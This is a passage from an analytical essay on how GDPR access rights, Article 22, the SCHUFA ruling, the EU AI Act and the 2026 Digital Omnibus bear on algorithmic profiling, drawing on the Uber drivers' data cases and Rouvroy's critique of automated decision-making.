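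CK spent years obtaining information about one score. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the same access right together, and their experience is the best evidence against Rouvroy's view that transparency leaves people stuck inside the system.

The drivers, most of them based in Britain, brought their claims in Amsterdam with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data. The companies objected that the union had its own purposes. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the court of first instance ruled that drivers do not abuse their rights by seeking data to clarify their employment position or collect evidence against a platform. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, records that Ola had to give access to the information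 behind its earnings profiles and fraud scores, but the court refused the drivers many other categories of data.

The drivers did better on appeal. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), analyses the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's three judgments of 4 April 2023. The drivers had asked how the companies match them with passengers, set fares and calculate the probability that a driver is committing fraud. The court granted most of the requests and turned down one driver's. It required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. It also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything.

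The court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš regrets this limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and he points out that the Austrian authority had read the provision more broadly in 2020. Winning in court also did not ensure that the drivers received the information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision in a case about dismissed drivers. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

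A larger project shows what drivers can learn by pooling their data. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange on data that 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber through access requests. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and Uber's reply to each request typically contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers wanted to know what changed after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023. Until then, Uber had kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Afterwards, it set the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately for each trip, and drivers could not see what the passenger had paid.

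Binns and colleagues found that Uber's median share rose in the year after the change and reached 50% on some trips. Most drivers earned less per hour, although a few earned more. Drivers also spent more time waiting unpaid and could no longer predict what a trip would pay from similar past trips. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes in 2023. But Uber's share of a fare is a recorded figure. No driver could have established the pattern from his own trips, and from December 2024 Uber disclosed only a weekly average.

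Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a job until he drops the passenger off, but a British employment tribunal had ruled that time spent logged in and available also counts. The drivers had the researchers calculate hourly pay both ways. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that a company's interests are likely to shape how it collects and arranges the data people obtain through access requests. But with the tribunal's definition, the drivers could use Uber's own records to dispute the company's account of their pay.

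This counts against Rouvroy's 2013 claim, because information from inside the system reached a union, researchers and a court, where people could contest what the company did. It fits better with her 2014 interview, where she said that people need more public space rather than more privacy, and that the weaker party must have ways to contest its classification. In her talk that year, she called rights over personal data necessary but inapplicable to sorting people into categories. The drivers show that these rights can apply to such sorting when enough people exercise them together, although each request is still individual and the law does nothing to organise them.

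Uber's drivers knew who their fellow drivers were and had a union, while the members of Ana's cluster are strangers to one another. But she does not have to find her cluster first, because she and the lender's other applicants can pool what it tells them. German activists did this in OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected access requests to look for bias in the scores of the country's main credit bureau. If enough of the lender's applicants did the same, they might find a link between the hour of application and refusals. They would then know what to ask the lender to justify, though Article 15 would not oblige it to answer.

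## Automated decisions, Article 22 and the AI Act

If the lender's software turns Ana down and no employee looks at her application, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. It comes closer to Rouvroy's concern than consent or access does, because it restricts what an organisation may do to a person on the basis of a profile. Her 2016 report and 2020 interview predate the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and neither examines the wording of Article 22. Applying her arguments to these two laws is therefore an inference.

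### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to have an organisation decide about them by automated means alone, for example by profiling them, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if:

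- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. It may base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest that the law recognises.

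Under the consent exception, Ana's explicit agreement still doesn't solve the problem of the neighbours' data. The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. A lender that could have a clerk read each application will struggle to show that it needs to automate, but one that makes thousands of small loans may argue that it couldn't offer them at the same price without automation.

The safeguards apply only after the decision, and only if Ana uses them. She can send the lender her work roster and ask a clerk to look again. The clerk must consider the roster, but Article 22 does not require him to justify the refusal in light of her night shifts. Rouvroy's proposed duty to give reasons would require that justification.

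### Why staff follow recommendations

The word "solely" lets organisations avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each result. Rouvroy's 2016 report explains why the employee's confirmation may make little difference. She uses the term "prescriptive force" for how strongly a system's output binds, persuades or nudges the people who receive it.

Part of this force depends on whether the system is meant only to inform or also to recommend or decide. Part of it is physical, as in the airport system Rouvroy imagines, which detects suspicious behaviour and, besides alerting the guards, stops the lifts and escalators and closes the doors to public areas. Ignoring the alarm would in effect close the airport, so the guards have to act whatever they think of the alarm.

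An ordinary recommendation can be almost as hard to resist because of how managers organise the work. A clerk who overrules the software spends time on the file and lowers his measured output. If the borrower then defaults, the clerk has to answer for it, though he could have blamed the computer if he had followed the recommendation. Rouvroy adds that he will have to defend his decision with arguments at least as quantifiable as the prediction, which leaves no room for clemency or generosity. Staff who rarely judge cases for themselves may eventually lose the ability to do so.

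Rouvroy offers this as a plausible account of how offices work, but gives no measurements, and she concedes that staff sometimes ignore a recommendation. A low rate of overruling would not prove her right. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommended refusals and reverses 20. He may have deferred to the software on the other 980, or read the files and agreed with it. To find out, the lender could give clerks comparable files with the recommendation hidden. If they then approved 150 in 1,000, the recommendation would account for most of the difference between 20 and 150.

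### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the legal side of this problem in December 2023. The German credit bureau SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, a German citizen who had been unable to get a loan because of SCHUFA's information asked the bureau how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her general information about the data but withheld the variables that had influenced her result, which it said were secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only advised them.

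In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", which Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. It also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit bureau would not have to give the customer an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give one because it did not know the method.

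The Court thus gave legal weight to what Rouvroy calls prescriptive force. It looked at how banks used the score and did not treat an employee's signature on the refusal as decisive. The finding also fits her expectation that staff turn recommendations into decisions, though it does not show whether bank employees deferred to the score or reached the same assessment themselves. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. A regulator can therefore enforce it before Ana has complained or even heard of the profile.

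The judgment sets no threshold for "draws strongly", so a lender that combines a score with several other factors can dispute whether the ruling applies. Ana's lender calculates its own profile, so she could not use the ruling directly against an outside bureau. She would have to argue that a clerk who always confirms the result adds nothing to the decision. The EU's data protection authorities would support that argument, since they count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

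Article 22 also does not cover building a profile, which happens before the lender makes a decision about anyone. It may not cover small effects either. Suppose the lender accepts everyone with Ana's three traits but charges them one percentage point more on a loan of €1,000. Each borrower pays about €10 extra a year, which a court might well find insignificant. If 5,000 people borrow on these terms, the lender collects an extra €50,000 a year by using the profile, but Article 22 applies to the effect on each person separately.

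### Proving the absence of discrimination

Rouvroy's proposal on the burden of proof addresses effects on groups. She starts from an argument for profiling that she attributes to the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. Software that ignores socially recognised categories could spread surveillance more evenly than human officers do, and the majority may dislike this because they would prefer the burden of surveillance to fall on small groups without political power. Rouvroy answers that such software can still discriminate indirectly, as in her example of the employers' records.

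Rouvroy thinks the people affected would find discrimination very hard to prove, partly because the employer or lender using the software usually did not intend to discriminate. The employer or lender can also say it treated someone differently because of a model, not because the person belonged to a protected group. Listing sensitive kinds of data does not solve the problem either, because shopping records may reveal a person's illness or religion.

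EU equality law already requires a defendant to disprove discrimination once the claimant presents facts that suggest it. But Ana sees only her own file, so she may never be able to present such facts. Rouvroy would remove this requirement by shifting the burden of proof to the lender. In her discussion, Rouvroy makes the shift depend on suspicion or opacity, but her proposed wording for the Convention has no such condition and covers everyone who bases decisions on automated processing.

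A duty without conditions is more useful to people who don't know they belong to a cluster, but it is also harder to carry out. Suppose the lender refuses 9% of women and 6% of men. EU law may allow the difference if the lender pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, so the figures alone are not enough to show that it is unlawful. If the lender makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A regulator would have to say in advance which groups the lender must compare and how large a difference matters.

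To compare refusals by ethnic origin, the lender also has to know or estimate its applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law discourages it from collecting. People who type their names in lower case are even harder to protect, because no equality directive covers them. Rouvroy's choice of Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights helps a little, because the article's list of prohibited grounds ends with "other status", but it is doubtful that a court would apply that term to a typing habit.

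### How far the AI Act shifts the burden

The AI Act places most of its duties on organisations. Providers develop AI systems or put their names on them, while deployers use the systems, and the two have different duties. A lender that builds and uses its own system is both a provider and a deployer.

The AI Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring. This ban covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Rouvroy made a similar distinction in her 2020 interview with the Green European Journal. She saw possible benefits in adjusting motorists' premiums to how they drive, but called it highly problematic to adjust premiums to what people buy at the supermarket. The ban does not obviously help Ana, because the lender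 took her three traits from loan applications and used them for loans.

The Act also bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use a system to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Like Article 22, the ban uses the word "solely", and Rouvroy's worry about staff who follow recommendations applies here too. However, the requirement of prior facts lets a court check more than whether an officer signed off.

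The high-risk category falls between the banned uses and ordinary software, and it includes listed uses in employment, education, law enforcement and the assessment of creditworthiness. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. Ana's profile is therefore high-risk, provided that the lender's software meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The flight price in Rouvroy and Berns's example is not high-risk, because airline pricing is not on the list.

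For high-risk systems, the Act requires work that nobody has to request:

- **Data governance.** Providers must examine their training data for biases and keep track of where the data came from and how staff prepared them. Rouvroy complained in 2016 that an explanation of the algorithm would omit exactly this information. Under the Act regulators can inspect it, though Ana has no general right to see it.
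- **Human oversight.** Providers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, resist the tendency to over-rely on it and overrule it. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.
- **Impact assessment.** Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They have to identify the groups likely to be affected and tell the regulator the result.
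- **Notice.** Deployers must tell people when they use a listed system to make decisions about them or to help make such decisions, which is close to the visible note that Rouvroy wanted on personalised offers.

The oversight rule correctly identifies the danger but regulates only some of its causes. A trained clerk with full authority to overrule the software will still hesitate to do so if his manager counts the files he closes in an hour. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a roster, but the Act sets no minimum time.

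Providers must also show a regulator, on a reasoned request, that a high-risk system meets the requirements, which partly shifts the burden of proof. They have to show that they examined the data, managed the risks and kept records. A lender might follow every procedure and still refuse too many women, whereas Rouvroy would make the lender prove something about its decisions. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance before putting the system into service.

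Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but Ana has to invoke it herself. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers most of the listed high-risk uses and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. It does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision in which a clerk confirms the system's recommendation. The "main elements of the decision" might include the lender's justification as well as the system's logic, but the text does not explicitly require the lender to consider Ana's circumstances.

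### What became of the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws, together called the Digital Omnibus, to simplify the EU's digital rules. The part on the AI Act is now law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that this includes credit assessment. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The bans on social scoring and on predicting crime solely from profiles have been in force since February 2025.

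For now, Ana's lender has no duty under the Act to assess its profile's impact or to train the clerk. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so the lender could argue that Ana can't invoke it before December 2027 either.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as help for companies that have to comply, with the main provisions intact. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that one change extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which may make Rouvroy's proposal more workable. A lender allowed to check its refusals by ethnic origin has less excuse for not knowing whether it discriminates, but it also holds more sensitive data.

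The part on the GDPR is still a proposal. It needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote. This Council is separate from the Council of Europe. The governments were due to settle their position in June 2026, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the Parliament is expected to have its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that, so as of December 2026 Article 22, the right of access and the definition of personal data are unchanged.

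The Commission wanted Article 22 to allow solely automated decisions under certain conditions, and to say that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The governments dropped the change in an early compromise, a move EDRi welcomes in *The Digital Omnibus*. Their draft of 22 June, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restates the right not to be subject to such decisions but keeps the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". In the Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

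A sensible argument for the looser reading is that a human could take almost any decision about a loan, so under a strict test of necessity the contract exception would almost never apply. Lenders would then have to rely on consent, which Rouvroy considers the weaker protection. But if lenders no longer have to show why they need to automate, Ana's protection shifts from a limit that binds them in advance to a review that she has to request. Given what Rouvroy wrote about prescriptive force, she would probably expect little from that review.

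The Commission's change to the right of access would have mattered more to the Uber drivers. AK EUROPA (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that people could request their data only for data protection purposes. The drivers wanted theirs to dispute their pay. The Council's narrower June draft requires the controller to demonstrate that the person has an abusive intention. Its examples include offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit and trying to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". Companies would no doubt test whether the second example covers workers who collect evidence for a lawsuit. In netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, Muna Turki reports that researchers for the European Trade Union Institute expect the Commission's proposal to weaken employees' data rights.

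The Commission also proposed that information need not count as personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. That would have written a broad version of the EDPS v SRB ruling into the GDPR and made it easier for analytics companies to build profiles outside data protection law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the existing definition in October and added rules on pseudonymisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

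Supporters of the package think the present rules cost too much and leave too much to regulators. Irish ministers, who chaired the October talks, expect lower compliance costs and more innovation. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) makes the industry's case for rules that let European technology companies grow. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames the data protection authorities for reading the GDPR as a "law of everything". It doubts that new exemptions will help while the same authorities interpret them.

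Rouvroy's earlier statements suggest where she would disagree. In 2016 she noted that Convention 108 and the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of scientific research but not "freedom to innovate", and she warned against confusing the two. In the 2020 interview she wanted the EU to invest in its own databases, expertise and AI, and regretted that it lagged behind. But she called for strong competition law with appropriate financial penalties, rather than talk about ethics and AI task forces, because a few large companies were gathering data outside democratic control. She also proposed treating data as toxic waste rather than as a good, with public rules on their use and openness about their origin and destination, and neither part of the Omnibus starts from that view.
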